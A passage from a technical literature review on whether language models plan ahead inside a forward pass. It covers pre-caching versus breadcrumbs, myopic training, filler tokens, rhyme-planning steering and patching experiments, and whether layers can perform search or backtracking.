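| A learned statistical regularity can't be planning | Usage | Agreement on whether the word describes a process or its origin |
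| Planning requires search, ideally with backtracking | Usage | Agreement on which field's definition to follow |
| A single forward pass can't search or backtrack | Fact | Analysis of what the layers can compute, and experiments on what they do |
| Language models retrieve plans and don't assemble them | Fact | Unfamiliar problems, together with evidence from inside the model |

A system could satisfy one critic but not the other. A car's route finder compares many roads and abandons the bad ones, so it searches in cgdl's sense, but few people would say it does higher-order reasoning. Someone who deduces from two clues that a meeting must be on Thursday has reasoned logically without trying alternatives. *axes of planning in llms partial lit review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise treats the number of options a model considers and the depth of its forward-looking constraints as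 separate dimensions of planning.

If researchers found that Claude compares "rabbit" with "habit" and rejects one, that would largely answer cgdl's objection. lsy could still say that the word misleads the public, perhaps with more reason, since news of the finding would encourage people to think of human deliberation. Anthropic could largely meet lsy's objection by adding a sentence to its summary explaining that "planning" here means preparing a later word and writing toward it. cgdl would still want to know whether the model had searched. Kambhampati is harder to satisfy than either, because he counts planning as a form of reasoning and thinks that reasoning often requires search.

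## Does the model prepare for later words, or is the information a by-product?

Search and higher-order reasoning are demanding requirements for planning. A much weaker one is that the model computes something now to help it produce a later word. Even this is hard to establish, because a model's internal state can contain information about later words when the model has done nothing to prepare for them.

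### Reading later words from one state

Before the couplet experiment, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested in *Future Lens* how much a single internal state reveals about the words further ahead. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the state at "in" from one layer into a run on an unrelated prompt, then supplied "New" and checked whether the model continued with "York". The model's only information about the original sentence came from the copied state and the word "New".

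With a prompt trained for this purpose, GPT-J predicted the word after next correctly in over 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that uses only the preceding word. Accuracy ranged from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident. The test used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was probably more predictable than average.

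This result doesn't show that the model prepares for "York". To predict "New", it has to work out that Madison Square Garden is in New York, and the same information then makes "York" easy to predict. A probe or a transplant would find this information whether or not the model was preparing for "York".

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, called the two possible explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the result is also useful at later positions. "New York" could easily be a breadcrumb. A model would be pre-caching if it added up a bill while it was still copying out the items, then wrote the total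 at the end.

Wu and colleagues put "deliberately" in quotation marks when they describe pre-caching. The distinction between preparation and by-product is about which computations training rewarded, and it doesn't require the model to have intentions.

Training can reward preparation because a bad prediction at one position also changes how the model computes earlier states. Let ℓⱼ be the penalty for the prediction at position j, and let L be the sum of these penalties. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of L, which gives the direction of change that raises the penalty fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The weights are the same at every position, but we can write ∇ᵢ for the part of the gradient that comes from their use at position i:

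∇L = Σ ∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σ ∇ᵢℓⱼ (for every j > i)

The terms ∇ᵢℓᵢ improve each position's own prediction. The terms ∇ᵢℓⱼ, which exist because later positions read the keys and values at position i, are the training signal for pre-caching. Suppose position 9 reads something from position 4 and then predicts badly. The term ∇₄ℓ₉ changes the weights so that position 4 supplies something more useful next time, whether or not this helps its own prediction.

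"Myopic" training stops later errors from changing how the model computes earlier states. The model can still read earlier positions and learn which information to use from them. A myopic model can therefore use breadcrumbs, but training does not reward it for pre-caching. Wu and colleagues measure how much pre-caching helps by the difference between a myopic model's penalty and an ordinary model's, which they call the myopia gap. They also prove that myopic training reaches the intended kind of solution, but the proof assumes a much simpler penalty function than a real network has.

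### A task that rewards preparation

The team first built an artificial task in which preparation should pay off. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch, which is on with probability p. The correct output is:

- xₙ, if the switch is off
- sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), if the switch is on

The sine of the current number never helps with the current output. But a two-layer model does best if it computes that sine immediately, so that later positions can use it in their sums. Otherwise it has to compute ten sines at once in a single layer.

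Models with ordinary training learned to prepare. After the first layer, a probe could read the sine of the current number, but it could read the sines of earlier numbers only after the second layer. These probes are more informative than usual because they were linear and couldn't have computed the sine themselves. The myopic models hardly learned the task. The table gives each model's error divided by p. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

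| Probability that the switch is on | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Error with myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

When p is 0.01, there is a 90% chance that no later position will need a given sine (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The ordinary model still computed the sine, so a transformer can learn to prepare even for something that will probably not happen.

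### Ordinary text and larger models

The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The average penalty was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the myopic model, and 5.33 for a third model that couldn't read earlier positions at all. Reading earlier positions therefore lowered the ordinary model's penalty by 2.05. The myopic model got 94% of that reduction, even though its training didn't reward preparing for later words.

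The remaining gap of 0.12 means that the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability, on a geometric average. Preparing for later tokens also seemed to do little harm to its prediction of the next one. When the team trained another model solely for next-token prediction, using the ordinary model's stored states, the penalty fell only to 3.26. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain more than pre-caching in small language models.

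They then tested Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the myopia gap grew with size, which they took to mean that pre-caching matters more in larger models. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result, because they started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way. Some of the gap may come from the disruption of switching training methods, which could affect larger models more. But the myopic models may also have kept some of their old pre-caching, which would make the measured gap too small.

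In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the next one. They added an extra step after every token, so that the model could store one state for later use and make its prediction from another. This lowered the penalty by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. Compared with models that had the extra step without the separation, the separation lowered it by about 0.02 at every size. The conflict seems real but small, and the improvement seems to grow with model size mostly because of the extra computation.

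Pre-caching matters much more in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply, and on four-digit by eight-digit problems the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic model 26%. When they padded five-digit numbers with zeros to ten digits, the ordinary model improved, while the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%. Predicting another zero takes almost no computation, so the ordinary model had apparently learned to use those positions for the multiplication.

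*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that models can benefit from "filler" tokens, whatever the tokens are. The post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports the same effect in a far larger model, Claude Opus 4.5. When the model had to answer competition maths problems without written reasoning, adding text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Continuing a count doesn't require solving a maths problem, so the model was probably doing work at those positions that only the later answer needed.

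### Useless now, but not learned for later

The filler result still doesn't prove pre-caching, because it could also come from what Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps at some positions, the model may also compute it where it has no immediate use. Claude might work on the maths problem during the filler simply because it does so at any position after the question. Myopic training doesn't remove circuit sharing, so a small myopia gap doesn't show that every early feature was useful when the model computed it.

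Rofin and colleagues estimated each influence in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, but a probe can still partly read their contents from the model. Rewards for predicting the next move had no clear influence on the features that encode these squares. Pre-caching had a positive influence (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 3.05), and circuit sharing probably had a larger one (2.93 to 9.91).

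Wu and colleagues also trained small models on simple children's stories. The myopic models had a penalty of 3.29, against 2.53 for ordinary ones. This gap is about six times as large as the one for GPT-2, although the models and texts were different. The myopic models represented grammar about as well as the ordinary ones, but pre-caching had more influence on a feature that represented how far into the story a passage came.

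The team's last experiment, on Google's Gemma 2, supports the opposite conclusion. They switched off one feature at a time and measured the ratio of its effect on later tokens to its effect on the next token. A high ratio suggests that a feature is pre-cached. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, much as Pal and colleagues had done, and found that the maps relied less on features with a high ratio. They called this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis" and concluded that look-ahead does not come from implicit planning.

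This conclusion is reasonable for the kind of information that *Future Lens* found, but it is too broad as a claim about planning. The maps learn what predicts later tokens in typical text, where cases like "New York" are common and rhymes are rare, so a rhyme that a model chose at a line break could have a high ratio and still contribute almost nothing to them.

### Preparation without a plan

A model can prepare for later positions without representing any later word, so pre-caching can matter a great deal in the stories and still contribute little to look-ahead. If a text contains the name "Harry Potter", the model can record at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, attention finds the position with that record and copies "Potter". The record may be of no use until then. Rofin and colleagues found that myopic models couldn't learn to solve a toy task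 that required a similar record.

In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) examined this kind of record in models that use one set of weights to build the stored states and another to predict the next token. The stored states kept information about the previous token up to their last layer, but a probe on them predicted the next token only about as well as guessing from the current token alone. Disabling the three attention heads that did most to record previous tokens raised the penalty on repeated text by 0.095 to 0.202, while disabling comparison heads raised it by at most 0.020.

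Keeping such a record prepares for later words, but it is more like making an index than making a plan. Pre-caching counts as planning only if the model also prepares something about what it will write.

### Reading a whole response from the prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the much broader claim that models plan parts of an entire response as soon as they have read the prompt. They trained probes on the state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted the length of the response, the number of steps in a solution, which animal would appear in a story, which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining its reasoning, and whether an answer would be correct. For response length and choice of animal, the two predictions they compared across model sizes, the probes worked better on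 larger models within each family. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes, so the state contains information that the model can't easily report.

Dong and colleagues count any non-trivial prediction by a probe as response planning, which would include predictions based on by-product information. For example, their list includes whether an answer will be correct. A probe can predict this if the state contains information about how hard the question is, but a model doesn't plan to get hard questions wrong. Similarly, a probe can predict a long response from a request for an essay before the model has prepared any of it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether these representations influence the response. Ma and Rui found with rhymes that a probe can succeed even where changing the state has almost no effect on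 the output.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) improves on the length experiment by comparing its probe with simple guesses, such as the typical length, or the typical length minus what has been written so far. Without such a comparison, a probe may look accurate only because most responses in the data have similar lengths.

The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much the computation before the first output token shared with the states behind later tokens. This overlap faded quickly when models generated strings from a formal grammar, but lasted much longer when they had to find a path. This makes sense, because the right first step on a path can depend on the rest of the route. But information about later steps was then already useful for choosing the first step, so the result can't show pre-caching.

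### "Anticipation" or "planning"

If breadcrumbs were the whole explanation, "anticipation" would be a better word than "planning". The model would have information about likely later words only because it needed that information to predict the next token. Olah's "An astronomer" example fits this description, since even a myopic model could learn to work out the noun so that it can choose the article. People who call this planning do so because a later word determines an earlier one, not because the model does any work in advance.

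Pre-caching would justify the word "preparation", which covers all of it, including records of previous tokens. "Planning" is more natural when the model prepares a particular later word or result. The experiments suggest that small models rely mostly on breadcrumbs in ordinary text. The evidence for larger models is thinner, although the filler experiment makes it hard to believe that they compute only what is needed to predict the next token.

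Researchers could test the couplet case by training ordinary and myopic models on verse and checking whether both represent the rhyme at the line break. If only the ordinary model did, that would be good evidence of pre-caching. If both did, the early representation could be a by-product of predicting the next word or of circuit sharing. Even then, the model might use it to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme, and "anticipation" would be too weak a word for that.

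## Does the expected word shape the words before it?

A model could choose a rhyme at the line break, store it until the last word and write everything in between without using it. Few people would say that the model had planned the line. Since the Claude experiment, researchers have therefore mostly tested whether an internal representation causes a later word, which Lindsey and colleagues called forward planning, and whether the same representation also shapes the text leading to that word, which they called backward planning. Later researchers have kept both terms.

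### Three definitions and where they differ

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if it has a representation of a later word or concept that causes it both to write that word at least two tokens later and to write a context that "licenses" the word, meaning one that the word fits. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would probably write "is" anyway, so this would meet the first condition (forward planning) but not the second (backward planning).

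*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, apparently an earlier version of the same paper, called this definition "stringent", and it is much stricter than the one Dong and colleagues used. Hanna and Ameisen repeated that team's experiment on predicting a story's animal, and the probe worked about as well as before on the same Llama model. They then replaced the model's state in every layer at the end of the prompt with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal weren't specific to it either. For example, one story introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

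*What's the plan?*, by Maar, Paperno and colleagues, defines forward planning as creating a representation that encodes properties of a later "goal" token. Backward planning means using that representation to generate the tokens in between. Planning is "successful" if the representation causally affects the goal token and the tokens in between make the goal token more likely.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set two requirements for a feature. The first, future-token encoding, is that the later token is among those the feature most strongly promotes. The second, precursor influence, is that suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later one, and removes the later token from the output. They label a case "can't say" if the later token already appears in the prompt or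 if suppression produces nonsense.

All three definitions require an intervention, but they would classify some cases differently:

| What happens in the model | Hanna and Ameisen | *What’s the plan?* | Nainani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early representation causes a later word but doesn't affect the words in between | Not planning | Forward planning only | Not planning |
| It fixes a rhyming sound, not a particular word, and the line leads up to that sound | Planning | Planning | Not planning, unless a feature also promotes the particular word |
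| Removing it changes the whole line, but the original words in between did not make the later word more likely | Not planning | Planning, but not successful | Planning |

The last row matters because a strong intervention can make a model write a completely different sentence. The later word then disappears whether or not the model had been writing toward it. Also checking whether the words in between suit the later word reduces the risk of treating its disappearance as evidence that the model was writing toward it.

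These definitions make the 2025 claim about Claude more precise, but not all of them are independent of it. Ameisen and Callum McDougall both co-wrote the Claude paper, and McDougall also co-wrote *What's the plan?*.

### "An accountant"

The best published evidence for both kinds of planning comes from the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Claude 4 Sonnet wrote them, and the researchers filtered them by hand and rewrote them where necessary. The expected noun required "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. They put one completed example before each description because the models otherwise often continued with something other than an article.

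Five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all chose "a" correctly in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. This is easy because "a" is the more common article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well with "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", and of the two in the middle, the larger did better with "an".

The smaller models make mistakes even though they can find the later word. In a second task, the models had to continue sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The smaller models wrote "are" and then the correct number, producing "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number in time to write it but didn't use it to choose the verb, which is the difference the two-part test is meant to detect.

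In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" help produce "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these features just happen to push the output directly toward "an", with no further computation. They changed the features again while holding all the model's other features fixed, so that only a direct push could have an effect. Removing the features now did less harm than before, and strengthening them worsened the choice of article as often as it improved it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, probably the ones that promote "an".

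Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, much like a long word. Hanna and Ameisen replied that they found similar planning features when a model wrote "there is 1 dog left", where such a unit is much less plausible.

This experiment measured the article, so it is mainly evidence of backward planning. To test forward planning, the researchers strengthened the same features while the models continued short stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, but rarely with "a" or "an" before it. The features can therefore cause the noun, but they affect the article only when the context requires one.

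*What's the plan?* found a related effect in all 23 models it tested, starting at 1 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues paired nouns such as "elephant" and "whale" and steered the models toward one or the other at the end of a question. Steering toward "whale" made "a" more common and "an" less common. This is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that only the largest Qwen-3 model succeeded, because they tested whether a model chooses the right article without steering. When they strengthened the planning features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, those models also wrote "an" more often.

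The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun's first sound, not its meaning. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) identified a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to this sound and found that the direction affects which article the model chooses. The paper hypothesizes that the model anticipates the noun and then uses its sound, as people do.

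This kind of planning doesn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" has to agree with the noun, Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. They had more success with Chinese measure words, which resemble "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Using ten sentences, they replaced one sentence's planning features with another's. The measure word changed to match the new features in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. About half of this effect remained when they allowed only the features' direct effects, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

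In all these tasks, the planned word comes almost immediately after the word it affects. A model could do these tasks well and still be unable to prepare for a word at the end of a line.

### One couplet, step by step

*What's the plan?* illustrates the test over a longer distance with a couplet. Gemma 2 9B received the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" and continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick".

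To change the rhyme, Maar and colleagues collected lines ending in words like "brick" and lines ending in words like "pain". They recorded the model's internal state at the line break after each one and computed a steering vector:

v = 1.5 × (mean state after "-ain" lines − mean state after "-ick" lines)

They added v at the line break in only one layer. The model now favoured "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". The last word changed to the new rhyme, so something at the line break can determine how the line ends. This is evidence of forward planning for a rhyming sound, but it doesn't show that the model had chosen "trick" before it started the line, because the vector represents a whole family of rhymes.

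For backward planning, the important words are those after "enduring", where the two versions diverge. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the difference between two scores determines how much more likely one token is than the other:

P("sun") / P("every") = e^(score of "sun" − score of "every")

Without steering, the difference was −2.6, so "every" was about 13 times as likely as "sun". With steering, it was 5.48, so "sun" was about 240 times as likely as "every". The text up to that point was the same in both runs, so the change must come from the altered state at the line break.

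Maar and colleagues check whether the new words suit the new rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to finish what is left. If the model had been writing toward the rhyme, the rest of the line should still lead to it. For example, "rain" is an obvious ending for "And stood for years, enduring sun and", and "storm" would make more sense than "trick" after "enduring every".

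So the steered line is a better example of backward planning than the one Gemma wrote by itself. Gemma's other unsteered attempts ended in "strong against the trick" and "a testament to stick". These rhyme with "brick" but hardly make sense, as we would expect if the model had mostly improvised and then needed a rhyme.

The researchers also traced part of the mechanism to two attention heads, which read from the end of the first line and carry the rhyme to the position where the model is writing. Giving only these two heads the outputs they have under steering recovered 89% of the change in the score difference. Across four couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%. The heads read from the same place throughout the second line but mostly affect the output toward the end of that line.

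### Two results for couplets

Maar and colleagues applied these measures to models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with up to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families with 20 test lines each, and sampled 50 continuations of each line. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, and in nearly all of them it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

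When Maar and colleagues removed the first line and regenerated the last word, every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to their own rhymes. They concluded that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", though weaker in small models.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a different conclusion. They gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines on 43 topics. The largest model they analysed in detail, with 14 billion parameters, produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. According to its attribution graphs, the model begins the second line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of that line then make the model attend back to the end of the first line and bring the rhyming sound forward.

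The researchers tested this account with further interventions. Strengthening the features that represent the approaching end of the line made models with more than 0.6 billion parameters rhyme more than two tokens early. Suppressing those features reduced the share of lines that rhymed to below 20%, even though the researchers had chosen couplets that the model had rhymed successfully before. These results suggest that the model retrieves the rhyme shortly before producing it.

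The sound at the end of the first line still has a causal effect. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for that sound and strengthened those for another, the two larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a reasonable success rate, since these models normally rhyme only 50% to 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this effect as forward planning.

They then tested whether steering had made the earlier words in the line better suited to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original line and the steered line, and had the model finish both while steering it toward the new rhyme. If the steered line's earlier words suited that rhyme better, the model should have produced it more often from that line, but there was almost no difference. Steering did change words in the middle of the line, and in the larger models it changed them more than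 random sampling did, but the new words were no better suited to the new rhyme.

The models showed some signs of planning over a few words. In a small minority of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened features like this in the middle of ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote phrases such as "had a recurring dream", in which "recurring" prepares for "dream". But even in the largest model, only 10% of outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and had changed to suit that word.

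### Planned and improvised code

Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the opening line that Claude had received, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model, which is much smaller than the others that rhymed well, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers checked each token before "habit" and found no feature that met both of their requirements. Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word. At that point, some features for sounds seemed to combine with others for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find the same thing in Claude.

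The results for programming were mixed. The researchers selected 60 basic Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36.

One of the planned tasks asks for the largest number that can be made from a list of digits. The model begins with "digits.sort()", which puts the digits in order. A feature for "sort" is active before the model writes "digits". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with "max_num = 0" instead, never sorted the list and got the problem wrong. This resembles the "accountant" case, because the model writes "digits" so that it can sort them.

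Another of their examples is much less convincing. The task begins "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the correct formula contains "n + 2". Nainani and colleagues trace a plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find". The model has not yet read "tetrahedral" at that point, and later words can't change its state there. That state is therefore the same for any task that starts this way, so it can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature still changed the answer, so a feature can pass their test without encoding a plan, merely by helping the model reach the correct answer.

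The researchers also compared the instruction-tuned model with the base model, which was only trained to predict text. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been spread randomly over the 24 tasks, all six would have fallen in the planned group only about 1.3% of the time. The planned tasks may have been harder, though. Nainani and colleagues also found planning features in the base model, and concluded that instruction tuning improves planning but doesn't create it.

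### Information at the line break

Ma and Rui's probes found rhymes at positions that some models didn't use. They say a position has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. They call the position a "causally active planning site" if replacing the model's state there with its state from a poem with a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme.

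Ma and Rui's probes found more information about the rhyme at the line break in larger models. In ordinary prose, the probes did no better eight tokens ahead than a guess based on word frequency, so the rhyme result isn't just a general ability to predict text. But when Ma and Rui replaced the state in all layers at once, only one of their 14 models clearly used what was stored at the line break. The table shows how often the largest models and one smaller Gemma model switched to the new rhyme.

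| Model | State replaced at the last word of the first line | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads carry most of it. Replacing only what these heads carry to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% for replacing the entire state in the best layer. The estimates come from only five pairs of poems, and the success rate for replacing the entire state in that layer ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. But Ma and Rui found the same pattern in the three largest models using steering vectors and a larger set of poems.

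*What's the plan?* agrees with much of this. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They take success at the last word as evidence that the planned rhyme is represented there, whereas Ma and Rui say that these models simply "condition on" the rhyming word throughout the line.

Ma and Rui's description is the safer one. One of their first lines ends in "fright". In one of the lowest layers, they replaced the state at that word with the state from a version ending in "fear", and the model then wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". Very little computation happens by such an early layer, so the swap is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. Even a model that ignored the rhyme until the final word of the second line would then rhyme with "fear", so steering at the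 last word of the first line can't show that a model planned in advance.

A change at the line break is better evidence, because it leaves the last word of the first line intact. Jacopin tested this in Gemma 2 2B with pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for one rhyming word. Replacing the entire state at the line break switched the rhyme to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. That difference could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected an effect as small as 1.4%. Together with Nainani and colleagues' result, this makes it likely that Gemma models of this size improvise their rhymes, or at least don't store them at the line break.

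Neither Ma and Rui nor this patching experiment tested whether the words in between suited the rhyme, so their results concern forward planning. A model could have an active site at the line break and still write the middle of the line without using the rhyme. Another model could store nothing new at the line break, but read the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time it writes a token, and choose every word to suit it. The second model would arguably be better described as planning the line.

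### Why they disagree about backward planning

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Gemma-2-2B and the smallest Qwen-3 models show little or no planning in couplets, and the effects in both Hanna and Ameisen's study and *What's the plan?* grow with size. Model family matters too, since Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B does. But size and family can't explain all of the disagreement, because both studies tested Qwen3-14B, and one found backward planning in it while the other found no strong evidence of any.

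A more important difference is how the two studies measured success. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering before they regenerated the last word, so only the second line could lead the model to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer toward the new rhyme. The continued steering could hide a weak effect, because it pushes the model toward the right sound whether or not the rest of the line helps.

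Hanna and Ameisen also had the model complete the steered lines with steering turned off. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the original lines. The steered words may have suited the old rhyme less well, though some decline was likely anyway because the researchers had selected couplets where the original line rhymed.

Maar and colleagues' measure has the opposite weakness, because a line can lead to the right rhyme without any planning. For example, when Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3-14B the line "Whispers of dread in the quietest breath", it answered "A shadow that creeps through the darkness of death". Without the first line, a model might still finish the second with "death", but perhaps because both lines are about dread. The comparison with chance, which uses the average frequency of the other rhyme families, doesn't rule this out.

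The steered lines are better evidence, because the first line and its subject stay the same while the rhyme changes. But a steering vector for words like "night", "light" and "bright" may carry some of their meaning as well as their sound. The vector could then turn the line toward darkness or light, which would lead to the new rhyme without the model having worked back from it. This seems unlikely to explain the results for all ten rhyme families, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

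The studies also differ in how they steered the models. Maar and colleagues chose the best layer and position for each model and pair of rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen searched by hand for a steering strength that worked, and the rule they used to identify features misses many relevant ones, so their negative result could partly reflect an incomplete intervention.

Jacopin shows how much such choices can matter. The best steering strength varied from 1 to 25 between experiments. In one small Qwen model, replacing the injected feature with another increased the target word's probability from 3.5 times its normal value to 33,860 times. Even then, the probability was only 0.9%, so a ratio alone can make a very small effect look large.

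Jacopin also criticised the multiplier of 1.5 in *What's the plan?*, because the length of the steering vector ranged from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. This variation is a good reason to be careful when comparing models, but it doesn't undermine the results within each model. The vector is a difference between states the model produces, so a model with larger internal states will naturally have a longer vector.

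The models may also plan different things. Claude's features represented particular words, such as "rabbit", while the open models mostly seem to represent a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. A sound gives a model less to work back from than a word does. "Rabbit" suggests a comparison with a hungry animal, but a line ending in "-ight" could be about almost anything.

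"Backward planning" doesn't specify how far back the effect has to reach. Gemma's "sun and rain" and Qwen's "in the night" adjust only the last few words, which is enough to pass the regeneration test. Hanna and Ameisen were looking for preparation across the line and regarded these phrases as local planning. Claude's "like a starving rabbit" isn't much longer, although some of Claude's steered lines differed from the first word onward.

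Researchers could settle the disagreement more easily by applying both measures to the same steered lines from Qwen3-14B, then repeating the regeneration test with the last two, three and four words removed. The model would be planning a phrase if the rhyme became unpredictable as soon as "sun and" was removed, or the line if the first half of it still led to the rhyme.

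## Can a single pass compare alternatives, search or backtrack?

The couplet result doesn't by itself meet cgdl's demand for search, ideally with backtracking, because a model could write a whole line leading to "rabbit" without having compared it with another ending. Whether a forward pass could meet that demand depends on what a fixed number of layers can compute.

### Searching a small tree

Suppose someone has to get from a starting point S to a goal G. S leads to A and B. A leads to C and D, B leads to E and F, and only F leads to G. They first have to choose between A and B.

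Depth-first search follows one route as far as it goes before trying another. A program that takes the options in alphabetical order would proceed like this:

1. It goes from S to A and then to C, which is a dead end.
2. It returns to A and tries D, another dead end.
3. A has no options left, so it returns to S, goes to B and tries E, which also leads nowhere.
4. It returns to B, tries F and reaches G.

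The program makes eleven moves, and the four backward ones are backtracking. It has to store its route and the options it hasn't tried, and it can't compute its next move until it has the result of the last one. On a larger tree, it repeats the same few instructions more often.

A forward pass can't repeat an instruction as often as a problem requires, but it can work on many positions at once. Suppose each place in the tree has its own position in the text, and an early layer has recorded there which places it leads to directly. In the next layer, attention lets each position read the records of the places it leads to and add them to its own:

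| Position | Record at first | Record one layer later |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, D | C, D |
| B | E, F | E, F, G |
| F | G | G |

Only B's record now contains G, so a further layer can select B. The model has evaluated both options without backtracking. Each additional layer that extends the records this way can double their reach, from two steps to four and then eight.

"Search" is a fair name for the parallel method because it generates several courses of action, checks them against the goal and selects one. Like breadth-first search, a standard textbook method, it examines every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and never backtracks.

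A later layer can also suppress a candidate from an earlier one. An early layer might promote A because options like it are usually good, and a later layer might then detect that A doesn't lead to G and cancel that support. If B was active all along, the model has only chosen between two options. The model would be backtracking if rejecting A caused it to start working on B.

In principle, the architecture allows a single pass to backtrack on a small search tree. Someone could build a network where one block of layers tries option A and the next block tries option B if A has failed. Programmers call this unrolling a loop. But the number of layers limits the number of attempts, and training would have to teach each block the same skill separately, because the blocks don't share weights.

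### What the number of layers limits

The number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another, but this limit is weak when a model can merge steps. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites a theoretical result that the number of layers a transformer needs to determine whether two points in a graph are connected grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this for graphs whose connected points are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. Six layers are therefore enough for distances of up to 729 steps.

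Their algorithm is equivalent to multiplying a table by itself. Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if point i leads directly to point j, and 0 otherwise. Then

(A²)ᵢⱼ = Σ AᵢₖAₖⱼ (over every point k)

is above zero only if some point k provides a two-step route from i to j. Higher powers of A describe longer routes in the same way. Depth-first search gains much less from merging, because the program can't choose its next attempt until the present one has failed.

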